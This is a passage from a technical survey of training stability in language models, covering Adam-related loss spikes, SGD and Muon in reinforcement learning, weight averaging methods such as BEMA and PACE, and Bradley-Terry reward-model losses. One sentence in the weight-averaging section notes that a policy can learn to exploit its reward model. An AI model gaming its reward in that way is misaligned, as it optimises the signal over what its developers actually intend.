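3. The preconditioned sharpness passes its limit. An oscillation grows in the sharpest direction, and the loss rises once the curvature along the gradient itself is also too high. v is still falling.
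4. The gradients become large enough to turn v upwards, and the steps shorten.
5. The preconditioned sharpness drops below the limit and the loss falls again. The cycle can then restart.

They prove that this sequence occurs on ½θ² without momentum, given a suitable starting point and β2. They also prove that a run with a decaying learning rate still crosses the limit at some point if the rate falls as a power of the step number slower than 1/t and β2 is close enough to 1.

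This is compatible with Fong and Yang's description of v as negative feedback that holds Adam at the edge, because feedback can work and still be slow. They prove an upper bound on how many steps a run without momentum can spend above the limit on a quadratic that curves in only one direction. A return within 63 steps satisfies a bound of that kind and can still be too late to prevent a spike. With momentum, they found an exception in which the error keeps shrinking above the limit, because the weight's position and its momentum are out of line with each other. So crossing the limit doesn't always lead to a spike.

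### From one weight to a language model

In a two-layer network trained with β2 = 0.999, Bai and colleagues saw the raw sharpness settle early while the preconditioned sharpness kept rising because v was falling. The preconditioned sharpness crossed the stability limit at epoch 179, but the loss only began to spike at epoch 184, when the curvature along the gradient also crossed the limit. The loss was falling again by epoch 206.

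The next model, a Transformer with about 10 million parameters trained on synthetic reasoning sequences, had seven loss spikes. Before each one, v for the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) and for part of the attention layers shrank to 0.999003 of its previous value at each step. Pure decay at β2 = 0.999 would give a ratio of 0.999. This close match is probably the best evidence that v stops responding to the gradients in a network.

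Because batches are random, a single step with the curvature along the gradient above the limit was an unreliable warning, so the team required three such steps in a row. This rule identified all seven spikes. It uses the previous, current and next steps, so it detects a spike as it starts rather than forecasting it.

The largest model tested had 187 million parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked repeatedly at β2 = 0.999 and less often at 0.9 and 0.85. Gradients in some layers dropped shortly before the spike that the team studied in detail. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the loss and the lag in v probably act together in large models, and that they could not separate the two. They also did most of their curvature tracking with full batches.

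Spikes caused by the same instability can have very different effects on a model. In a separate experiment with 1,800 training sequences and 200 test sequences, some spikes had no lasting effect. Others followed a period of overfitting, and the test loss fell quickly afterwards. The worst kind ruined both the training loss and the test loss. Another kind left the test loss stuck at a higher level even though the training loss recovered, so an engineer who watched only the training loss would miss the damage.

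### Vanishing gradients at 546 billion parameters

Three years earlier, Molybog, Albert and colleagues at Meta had also blamed Adam, but for a different reason, in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023). They pretrained four language models with β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

| Parameters | Batch size | Learning rate (approx.) | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 10⁻⁴ | None |
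| 30 billion | 8,192 | 10⁻⁴ | None |
| 65 billion | 8,192 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Moderate |
| 546 billion | 65,536 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Severe |

Depth and batch size mostly grew along with the parameter count, so the comparison doesn't show which of them matters.

In the 546-billion-parameter model, gradients were orders of magnitude smaller in the early layers than in the later ones. In four layers the gradient norm was well below 10⁻⁸, the value of ε, so ε dominated the denominator of Adam's step. A weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ moves by η × 10⁻¹⁰/(10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁸), about a hundredth of its normal step, so the layer almost stops learning.

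In a run with huge batches, a layer that barely changes receives nearly the same gradient at every step. Molybog and colleagues call this correlation over time, and looked for it in the ratio m/√v, which is Adam's step without η and ε. The ratio had a bell-shaped distribution around zero in healthy layers, but clustered around two values, one positive and one negative, in layers that barely changed. The correlation does no harm while ε suppresses the step. But the other layers keep changing, and eventually a batch arrives that requires these early layers to change too. Their gradients rise above ε, and every weight in the layer takes a nearly full-sized step at once. The loss rises, the next gradients are larger still, and a chain reaction follows. It ends when the gradients vary so much that the correlation disappears and the ratio's distribution becomes bell-shaped again.

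The observations fit this explanation quite well. The team found layers with two-peaked ratios in the larger models but none in the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models, which never spiked. Gradients in the early layers jumped one step before the loss did. The explanation also covers why, in Google's PaLM run, the batches skipped around a spike caused no trouble when the engineers fed them in later. A batch would be dangerous only when the optimiser was already in a vulnerable state.

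The explanation of why the full-sized steps lead to divergence is weaker. It assumes that a long random vector is almost at right angles to the vector of its own signs, so a step that keeps only the signs of the gradient would hardly reduce the loss. This is wrong for normally distributed entries, where the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.8. The claim holds only if a few entries are much larger than the rest. Molybog and colleagues say that confirming Adam as the cause would require a run at similar scale with another optimiser, such as plain gradient descent, which they did not have.

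Both accounts begin with gradients that shrink in some layers. Molybog's then depends on an unusual batch, correlation and ε, whereas in Bai's, v falls too low for the curvature and recovers too late, which is enough to cause a spike. The 546-billion-parameter run had its severe spikes at β2 = 0.95, where old gradients drop out of v quickly, so a slow second-moment estimate can't easily explain every spike at that scale.

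### What β2, ε and clipping change

Lowering β2 makes v follow the gradients more closely, both when they grow and when they shrink. The table shows the effect on one weight, calculated from the update rules with β1 = 0.9.

| β2 | Steps for √v to halve if gradients vanish | Rise in √v after one gradient ten times its size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,386 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 138 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 27 | 144% |
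| 0.9 | 13 | 230% |

A lower β2 lets √v fall faster, so the run may reach the limit sooner, but it avoids the spike because v reacts within a few steps of the crossing. It also shrinks the oversized step that Kingma and Ba noted after a long series of zero gradients, from about 3.2η at β2 = 0.999 to 0.45η at 0.95. However, the step size becomes noisier because v averages fewer batches. There may also be a lower bound on useful values of β2. Fong and Yang show that if ε = 0 and β2 ≤ β1² (0.81 at the usual β1), Adam can repeat a four-step cycle forever without exceeding the limit.

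Molybog and colleagues also suggest lowering β1 and β2. The suggestion may be good, but their reasoning doesn't support it, because lower values average over fewer steps, not more as they claim.

The two papers give opposite advice on ε. A larger ε limits the size of the steps, because the denominator never drops below it. Bai and colleagues raised ε to 0.1 when the loss began to spike in their two-layer network, and the spike disappeared. Using 0.1 from the start also worked but could slow training, because once ε is much larger than √v, every weight gets the same effective learning rate and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. Molybog and colleagues recommend a smaller ε, or none, so that layers with tiny gradients never stop updating. They caution that a small ε is hard to combine with the low-precision arithmetic of large runs.

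Both could be right, because the default of 10⁻⁸ may be too small in one case and too large in the other. To cap the steps enough to prevent the spike on ½θ² at η = 0.001, ε would have to be about 0.000026, some 2,600 times the default. But the default is already large enough to freeze a layer whose gradients are around 10⁻¹⁰. Neither paper tests this directly by comparing a larger and a smaller ε in the same large model. Some current fine-tuning is closer to Molybog's advice. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) uses ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and β2 = 0.98 for supervised fine-tuning of its 1.2-billion-parameter models.

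Gradient clipping does little against this mechanism because it limits only large gradients, and the problem starts with small ones. Bai's 187-million-parameter model spiked despite a clipping threshold of 1. Clipping could even slow the recovery, since v is updated with the clipped gradient and therefore takes longer to grow. Setting a minimum value for v addresses the problem more directly. Bai and colleagues replaced every value of v below 0.01 with 0.01 and got much the same result as with a large ε, including the risk of slower training.

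### Reinforcement learning without running averages

The simplest optimiser with no second-moment estimate is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain update rule applied to random batches. Without that estimate, it avoids the problem of the estimate lagging behind the gradients. Researchers have long considered SGD a poor choice for Transformers, but *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested it in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most of the runs used GRPO, which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The paper compared AdamW (Adam with weight decay applied separately from the gradient) with SGD, SGD with momentum, and RMSProp, which keeps Adam's second-moment estimate v but not its momentum. The scores below are averages over six mathematics and science tests, for two limits on response length.

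| Model | Length limit (tokens) | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

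SGD matched AdamW, though it needed a much larger learning rate. It stayed close in a longer run of 500 steps, scoring 56.5 against AdamW's 57.1 at the shorter of two length limits, and on code it solved 8.7 percentage points more problems at the first attempt. Small differences in the table mean little because two of the six tests are competitions with only 30 problems each. At the 3,000-token limit, those two tests account for the whole drop in the Qwen3-8B score, from 55.8 to 47.1, when SGD used momentum.

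Mukherjee and colleagues offer two reasons why the averages matter less here. The first concerns momentum, the running average of gradients. In supervised fine-tuning, this average pointed in almost the same direction as the next gradient, with a cosine of 0.997. In reinforcement learning the cosine was −0.007, so the average contained almost no information about the next gradient's direction. This is consistent with the policy generating new data after every update.

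The second reason is that √v varied 22 times less across weights in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, so separate step sizes for each weight should matter less. This reason is less convincing because Adam's advantage depends on the relative differences in √v between weights. √v was also smaller overall in reinforcement learning, so the relative differences could be the same even though the absolute spread was narrower.

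SGD also changed far fewer weights. In Qwen3-8B, it detectably changed about 0.01% of them, compared with about 9% for AdamW. This is partly due to rounding, because Adam enlarges the updates to weights with small gradients, while many of SGD's updates to those weights are too small to change a number stored at low precision.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can work without v, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters. Whether removing v prevents failures is still unknown, because the team measured scores, not spikes or collapses. If lag in v were a common cause of collapse, SGD runs should collapse less often than Adam runs over many seeds, which would be fairly easy to test.

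### Muon

Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps momentum but has no second-moment estimate. It rescales the running average of a whole weight matrix's gradient so that all its independent directions have roughly equal strength. The step size then depends on the learning rate and the matrix's shape, and hardly at all on the size of past gradients. Engineers usually apply Muon to the matrices inside the network and leave embeddings and normalisation layers to AdamW. Bai's mechanism could still operate in those layers, since the embeddings were among the weights whose v decayed before each spike.

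The most direct measurement of Muon's steadiness comes from a pretraining pilot on about 25 billion tokens. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) measured how much the gradient norm changed from one step to the next in that pilot. The standard deviation of those changes was 0.077 with Muon and AdamW combined and 0.191 with AdamW alone.

*When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon with AdamW on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models were trained on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks that give a reward only at the end. Each run had 200 updates, and the main comparisons used five seeds. AdamW worked at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but gave erratic results at 3 × 10⁻⁶. Under one of the training objectives, its success rate fell to nearly zero at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above. Muon remained stable while taking steps 3.53 times as large as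 AdamW's at 10⁻⁶. With the smallest model, Muon raised the success rate late in training by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the objective, although the uncertainty interval for one of the three objectives included zero.

Muon's advantage seems to come from its larger steps. When Ruan and colleagues scaled them down to about AdamW's size, late success was 0.255, compared with 0.384 for AdamW and 0.656 for full-sized Muon. That change also altered how the step was shared among layers, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of step size. In the 3-billion-parameter model, AdamW at 3 × 10⁻⁶ learned almost as quickly as Muon, so Muon may tolerate only modestly larger steps than AdamW. Muon's steps were 3.53 times the baseline, which falls between the AdamW rate that was erratic and the one that failed, and the main comparison didn't test larger Muon steps.

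Muon can fail in reinforcement learning too. Ruan and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues (2026), who attribute these failures to Muon's rescaling. The rescaling gives all directions in the gradient equal strength, which amplifies the noise when most of those directions are noise.

In supervised fine-tuning, Muon offers little improvement over AdamW and is easier to misconfigure. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on four datasets for one epoch each, with a separate range of learning rates for each optimiser. Muon's best validation loss was equal to or lower than AdamW's on every dataset, by at most 0.012. Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and its results worsened sharply at higher rates, whereas AdamW tolerated a wide range. An engineer who reused AdamW's rate for Muon would get a worse model and might wrongly conclude that Muon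 is unstable.

Most open models were also pretrained with Adam. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found that switching to Muon for full fine-tuning degraded performance and disrupted what the model had learned, more so with stronger updates. The gap between the optimisers narrowed with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, limiting how much the model can change.

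## Gradient noise and weight averaging

Steep curvature and lagging averages can destabilise a run even if every gradient is exact. Sampling error in the batch gradients keeps the weights fluctuating even when the learning rate is safely below its limit. The variance of this error is inversely proportional to batch size. Developers often fine-tune with small batches because good examples are scarce and small batches give more updates for the same data.

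The jitter usually has little effect on the training loss. It can matter much more when the model generates text, because each token becomes part of the model's next input.

### How one token changes a whole answer

During supervised training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so a poor prediction of token 20 raises the loss once and doesn't change the input for token 21. When the model generates text, its own token 20 becomes part of the input for every later token, even if it is a poor choice.

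Suppose at some point in a story, a model gives "the" a probability of 0.301 and "it" 0.299, and always picks the likelier token. One update swaps the two probabilities. If the training text has "the" here, the loss on that token rises by 0.007, which is too little to notice in an average over thousands of tokens. But the model now writes "it", and the rest of its text continues from that word instead.

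Longer answers have more positions where an update can change the chosen token. If an update changes the token at 0.5% of positions, independently, the model's 200-token answers before and after the update will differ 63% of the time. Some of the new answers will be just as good, but in a calculation, one wrong digit near the start can ruin the result.

### From a simulated walker to stories

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, named this effect gradient variance amplification and studied it mainly in simulated robots. They trained networks to imitate an expert controller for a two-legged walker. The training loss measured how far each action was from the expert's, and the reward measured how well the network walked over 1,000 steps. The loss fell smoothly, but the reward could swing by more than half of its maximum within a short stretch of updates in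 which the loss varied by less than 1% of its range.

To rule out other causes, the team made the task as easy as possible. The expert was deterministic, the networks were large enough to copy it, and there were 900 demonstrations to learn from. The swings continued even when every step used fresh demonstrations, so they didn't come from a lack of data. Dropout and stronger weight decay didn't help either.

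In the most direct test, the team moved a trained network's weights short distances along two batch gradients. The imitation loss changed almost linearly, while the reward jumped erratically between neighbouring points. This shows the amplification without any further training. The effect depends on the task, and the reward swings were much smaller for simulated ants and humanoids.

Block and colleagues then trained a 270-million-parameter Transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. They gave successive versions of the model the same story openings and always took the most likely token, so any difference in the text came from the weights. A single update changed 89.2% of the completions early in training, 76.5% in the middle and 53.0% near the end, as the learning rate decayed.

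In one example, a boy and his dog find a ball. For nine updates in a row, the model wrote that they wanted to play with "the ball" and had them quarrel over it. After the next update, the model wrote "it" instead of "the ball", and had them share the ball with a girl. Two updates later, the model wrote that the ball fell into a pit and a frog brought it back.

The story experiment measured whether the text changed, not whether it got worse, so the evidence for swings in quality comes mainly from the walker experiment. The 2023 paper's tests of fine-tuning were limited and informal.

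### Averaging the weights

The remedy that worked best in these experiments was an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights:

θ̃ₜ = (1 − γ)θ̃ₜ₋₁ + γθₜ

θₜ is the current weights, θ̃ₜ the averaged weights, and γ the share that each new set of weights contributes to the average. With γ = 0.001, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. Unlike momentum, this average does not affect training and only changes which model the developer keeps. In the story experiment, a single update changed only 4.9%, 2.3% and 1.1% of the averaged model's completions at the three stages.

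A noisy version of the earlier quadratic shows why averaging works. Take the loss ½λx² and add to each gradient a random error ξ with mean zero and variance σ²:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ − ηξₜ

The weight never settles at the minimum because each step adds new noise while shrinking the old. Its long-run variance is ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)), or about ησ²/(2λ) when ηλ is small. Averaging multiplies this variance by about γ/(γ + ηλ).

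With λ = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the weight is typically 0.23 from the minimum. An average with γ = 0.01 reduces that to 0.07. In a flatter direction, with λ = 0.01, averaging removes only about 9% of the variance. The weight drifts so slowly there that neighbouring steps have nearly the same error, so averaging them cancels little of it.

Averaging also makes the averaged weights lag behind the current ones. If x starts at 10, after 50 steps the current weight has an expected value of 0.05, but the average is still 6.7. The lag takes about 500 steps to become as small as the average's remaining noise. A smaller γ reduces the noise further but makes the lag last longer.

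In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) analyse this trade-off for a flat average, which counts every step so far equally. The table adapts their results to a single weight that starts at distance D from the minimum and trains for t steps. The entries are approximate squared errors for a long run with a small learning rate.

| Weights kept | Error from noise | Error left over from the start |
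|---|---|---|
| Current weights | ησ²/(2λ) | D²(1 − ηλ)²ᵗ |
| Flat average | σ²/(λ²t) | D²/(ηλt)² |
| Flat average, corrected | σ²/(λ²t) | 0 |

At a constant learning rate, the current weights stay noisy, but the noise in their average keeps shrinking. The learning rate affects only the average's lag, not its noise term, and a higher rate reduces that lag. A developer who plans to keep the average can therefore train at a higher rate, provided the run stays within its stability limit.

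### BEMA removes the lag

The correction in the last row comes from adding up all the updates. On the quadratic, the total distance moved, xₜ − x₀, equals −ηλ times the sum of all past positions, minus η times the sum of the noise. Dividing by ηλt and rearranging gives

x̄ + (xₜ − x₀)/(ηλt) = −ξ̄/λ

where x̄ is the flat average of the weight and ξ̄ the average noise. The right-hand side doesn't contain the starting point, so the second term on the left removes the lag exactly. In the example above, the expected flat average after 50 steps is 1.99 and the correction is −1.99. Block and Zhang prove that no unbiased estimate of the minimum can have a smaller squared error in this model.

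The exact correction requires the Hessian, which is far too large to store for a language model. Block and Zhang's practical method, BEMA (bias-corrected exponential moving average), multiplies the distance moved by one shrinking number for all weights:

BEMA model = θ̃ₜ + αₜ(θₜ − θ₀), with αₜ = (10 + t)^(−0.2)

After 1,000 steps, αₜ is about 0.25, so BEMA takes a quarter of the current weights' change since the start of training and adds it to the averaged weights.

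Block and Zhang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for two epochs on about 930,000 examples from Tulu 3, an open instruction dataset. They used a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate, and repeated each run with two seeds. They compared the current weights, an ordinary EMA and BEMA. For each test question, they sampled 50 answers and averaged the accuracy, so the results include the effect of any amplification during generation.

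BEMA had lower training and test loss than both alternatives. It also reached higher peak accuracy in fewer steps on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems. It beat the ordinary EMA on high-school subjects from MMLU. It brought substantial gains on BoolQ with Gemma3-1B, but more modest gains with Llama3.2-1B. Answers in the wrong format usually counted as errors, so some of the improvement may come from following instructions better.

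The comparison may exaggerate the lag of an ordinary EMA because the averages were updated only every 400 steps, about 18 times per run. If the code follows the published algorithm, the starting model still made up about 70% of the EMA at the end of the runs used for BoolQ and GSM8K. An EMA updated more often might have done better.

BEMA can also overcorrect. When Block and Zhang changed the exponent from −0.2 to −0.1, which roughly doubles the correction after 1,000 steps, accuracy on BoolQ collapsed. They think the quadratic approximation probably fails that far from the average.

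### PACE trains for the average

BEMA changes only the model that the developer keeps. Au and Block (2026), in *Training for the Model You Return*, instead change the training to improve the averaged model. They treat this as a control problem in which a push is added to each update to bring the final average as close as possible to the minimum, with a penalty for large pushes. The exact solution for the noisy quadratic depends on the curvature and on an estimate of the minimum. Their practical method, PACE, uses the current average as that estimate and Adam's √v in place of the curvature.

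After each AdamW step, PACE pulls every weight towards its average:

θₜ ← θₜ + kₜ(θ̃ₜ₋₁ − θₜ₋₁), with kₜ = min(ηc(1 + t)^(−κ)/(√v̂ₜ + ε), 1)

The constant c sets the strength of the pull, and κ sets how quickly it fades. The pull is zero when the weights equal their average, so on the quadratic it damps the jitter without moving the minimum. Au and Block prove that, for a simplified version on a noisy quadratic, there is always a choice of pull that makes the average more accurate in the long run than it is under plain SGD.

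SmolLM2-1.7B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma3-1B were fine-tuned with PACE, AdamW and an ordinary EMA for one epoch on smol-smoltalk, a set of instruction conversations. PACE used a constant learning rate, while AdamW and the EMA each used their best decay schedule. PACE had the lowest validation loss on all three models, and the methods ranked in the same order across three seeds.

In a comparison on the smaller SmolLM2-135M, PACE reached a loss of 1.153, against 1.205 for AdamW with decay, so PACE gave the correct tokens about 5% more probability on geometric average. The gap widened at higher learning rates, where AdamW got worse, so part of PACE's advantage is that it tolerates rates too high for AdamW. All of these results are validation losses on existing text, so they don't show whether PACE makes generated answers steadier.

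### Larger batches and learning-rate decay

Given the variance formula ησ²/(2λ), jitter should also fall with a larger batch, which lowers σ², or a smaller learning rate, which lowers η. Block and colleagues tried both on the walker. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest reward during the middle half of training, with rewards scaled so that the expert's average is 1. Each entry is the median of three seeds.

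| Setting | Feed-forward network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 32, linear decay | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Batch of 512, linear decay | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Batch of 32, steeper (cubic) decay | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Batch of 32, linear decay, EMA | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Weight averaging helped by far the most. Larger batches helped less than expected if gradient noise were the cause. A batch 16 times larger should cut the spread of the weights by three quarters, but the Transformer's reward range fell by less than one quarter. Doubling the batch to 64 raised the feed-forward network's range to 0.44. The reward range need not shrink in proportion to the spread of the weights, but another cause is possible.

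Averaging cancels both gradient noise and oscillation at the edge of stability, so its success doesn't show which one is the cause. Varying the batch size is a better test, because larger batches reduce the noise but don't remove the oscillation. A fine-tuning experiment that did this while measuring the quality of generated answers would help separate the two explanations.

Each remedy has a different drawback. Larger batches need more computation for the same number of updates, or give fewer updates from the same data. The walker's Transformer ended with a higher imitation loss at a batch size of 512 (0.022) than at 32 (0.013). Block and Zhang add that scarce fine-tuning data often makes large batches impractical.

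Learning-rate decay needs no extra memory, but it slows progress as the rate falls and ties the run to a planned length. Au and Block point out that the model's loss before decay begins is higher than it would be after decay, so engineers can't easily judge the model partway through. In their pretraining runs with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, PACE at a constant learning rate reached a loss of 3.537, compared with 3.531 for AdamW with decay. Using PACE and decay together gave the best loss, 3.507.

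An EMA needs memory for a second copy of the weights, and BEMA needs a third for the starting weights. Averages also need tuning. On the walker, a feed-forward network's EMA ended with a reward of 0.41 when updated every 50 steps and 1.00 when updated every step. Averaging may add little by the end of a run that decays its learning rate to zero. In the story experiment, the current and averaged weights finished such a run with the same validation loss.

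### What averaging cannot repair

An EMA can dilute a short disturbance. With γ = 0.001, twenty bad steps make up about 2% of the average. It can't dilute a divergence in the same way, because the weights don't recover. If a weight grows to a million, a single step adds about 1,000 to its average. An overflow that turns a weight into "not a number" permanently turns its average into "not a number" too. The engineer then has to return to a checkpoint of the weights or the average from before the divergence.

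Averaging also helps only if the weights are scattered around a good model. If training has settled on a bad one, the average will be bad too, and if the policy has learned to exploit its reward model, averaging will preserve the exploit. It can't replace missing data either. With only 10 demonstrations, the walker's feed-forward network ended with a reward of 0.32, with or without an EMA.

In reinforcement learning, an ordinary EMA of the weights doesn't affect the rollouts, because the current policy generates them. Noise in the rollouts can therefore still destabilize training. A later section covers this problem and other causes of collapse. Researchers have also used weight averaging to preserve refusals during fine-tuning, which we discuss later with the evidence on safety loss.

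## Reward-model and preference losses

Weight averaging can help only if there is a good point for the weights to settle around. The standard reward-model loss may not have one, because a model that already ranks its training pairs correctly can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the scores in each pair. The choice of optimiser affects how quickly this happens, but not whether the loss has a minimum.

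### The Bradley-Terry loss

Lambert derives the loss from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. Each response i has a strength pᵢ > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as pᵢ = e^(rᵢ) makes the probability depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

To build a reward model, engineers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score r. For a pair with gap Δ = r_chosen − r_rejected, the loss and its derivative are

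L = −log σ(Δ)

dL/dΔ = −σ(−Δ)

A gap of 0 gives the chosen response a 50% chance of winning and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance and a loss of 0.05. Each step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with the same gradient weight, σ(−Δ), which is 0.5 for a tie and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

### Drifting scores and growing gaps

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. Its gradients on the two scores are equal and opposite, so it never pulls the pair's average score back once that average has moved. The average can move because both responses pass through the same weights, and an update that raises one score may raise the other too. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so the average can drift by different amounts for different prompts, and a score of 5 for a recipe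 and 2 for a poem doesn't mean that the recipe is better.

Drift does little harm as long as only the differences between scores matter, but it can reduce precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so two scores near 100 that differ by 0.2 can round to the same value.

The gaps can also grow without limit. If a model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores doubles every gap and lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as the gaps grow but never reaches it, so it has no finite optimum on perfectly separable data.

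Under gradient descent, the score gap grows more slowly as the gradient weight shrinks. For one pair with two freely adjustable scores and a learning rate of 0.1, the gap reaches 3 after about 110 steps, 6 after about 2,000 and 9 after about 40,000. Adam removes much of this slowdown by rescaling small gradients.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how unlimited gaps between scores can put the wrong response first in a ranking of three. The first response has a true score of 1 and the other two have 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the loss keeps falling as its score rises further above the first response's, no matter how many times the first two are compared. A policy trained on those scores would choose the third response.

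Zhu and colleagues also note that with enough comparisons of every pair, the fitted scores converge to the true ones. But real datasets usually have one label per pair, which is closer to the case of the third response. A reward model can't set the gap between each pair's scores independently, because all pairs share its weights, but a large network can come close by memorising the labels.

### Mislabelled pairs

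Suppose a reward model has learned to score the better response 3 points higher, but some labels are wrong. A correctly labelled pair has a gap of +3 and a gradient weight of 0.047, while a mislabelled pair has a gap of −3 and a weight of 0.953, about 20 times as large. If 5% of the labels are wrong, their combined weight is slightly greater than that of the other 95%. With a 5-point gap, the ratio between the two weights rises to 148.

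The effect of these wrong labels depends on whether the model can single them out. If one comparison appears many times with a quarter of its labels flipped, the pulls balance when

0.75 σ(−Δ) = 0.25 σ(Δ)

which gives e^Δ = 3, or a gap of log 3, about 1.1. The model then predicts the majority choice with 75% probability, matching the labels. Here the noise is useful, because it gives the loss a finite optimum. But if every comparison appears only once, a large enough network can fit each wrong label separately, and the gaps can again grow forever.

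Preference labellers often disagree. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, although some of their disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than mistakes.

### The one-epoch rule

The 2022 InstructGPT experiments fit this account. The 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates, and changes of up to 50% made little difference. Training for more than one epoch (pass over the data), however, quickly led to overfitting and clearly worsened the validation loss. If steep curvature had been the main problem, the learning rate should have mattered more.

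Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. Because of this repetition, the reward model overfitted in a single epoch when the pairs were shuffled into the dataset as separate examples. Putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same batch prevented this and greatly improved validation accuracy.

The team's 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower validation loss but trained less stably. The team did not say what form the instability took, so this finding is not evidence for any one explanation over another.

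A higher validation loss does not always mean a worse ranking. If a model ranks 75% of validation pairs correctly and the two scores in every pair differ by 1 point, its loss is 0.56. If the scores differ by 4 points and accuracy stays the same, the loss is 1.02. Engineers therefore need to track accuracy and loss separately.

Recent work mostly supports the one-epoch rule. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from Cohere, describes "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch" and attributes it to memorisation. *RLBFF* (2025) limited its Bradley-Terry models to one epoch because of known overfitting, but used three epochs for its generative reward models, which score a response by the probability of answering "Yes" or "No" to a question. Zhu and colleagues saw overfitting after one or two epochs in reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, so overfitting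 is not limited to very large models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls one epoch common practice but cites several studies with strong results after two or more.

Gradient noise is probably not the main cause. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of open reward models, reports that raising the batch size from 256 during development to 10,240 for the final runs had a negligible effect on performance. A 40-fold increase should remove most of the noise, although the learning rates also changed.

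Zhu and colleagues suggest that stopping early works because it keeps rarely compared responses near their starting scores. If all scores start equal, after one full-batch gradient step each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-response example, suppose the third response wins its only comparison. The first response then has about 461 net wins, the second −462 and the third 1. The first still ranks highest, but further training would push the third above it.

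### Changing the loss

Early stopping leaves the loss as it is, while other remedies alter it. Score centring adds a penalty on the sum of the two scores. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses this version to train a reward model for mathematical reasoning:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ(r_chosen + r_rejected)²

The penalty stops both scores from drifting in the same direction. It does not limit the gap between them, because scores of +50 and −50 sum to zero.

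Label smoothing does limit the gap. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε, so the loss becomes

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ

The extra term εΔ adds a constant penalty of ε per unit of gap, so the loss is now lowest at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε). *Command A* uses a related method, soft labels, with a target of 0.999 for its most trusted comparisons and 0.5 for ties. The table shows the gap at which each loss is lowest for a pair that always has the same label.

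| Loss | Stops drift | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | No | Infinite |
| With score centring | Yes | Infinite |
| With label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | No | 2.2 |
| With a soft label of 0.999 | No | 6.9 |
| With centring and smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Yes | 2.2 |

The evidence that these changes improve reward models is mixed. *BaseReward* (2025) tested score centring on a reward model for text and images and left it out of the default recipe. *GRAM* (2025) tested label smoothing on a generative reward model. Ordinary smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% on one measure and from 82.1% to 82.5% on another. A modified version reached 70.6% and 83.6% on the same measures.

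Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a penalty that restrains outliers by pushing the sum of a whole batch's scores towards zero, instead of centring each pair. They found that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the model's hidden states (the internal vectors from which the last layer computes the score) vary too widely, and they blame this for poor scores on unfamiliar inputs. Training can easily widen the gaps between scores by lengthening these vectors, since the score is usually a linear function of the hidden state.

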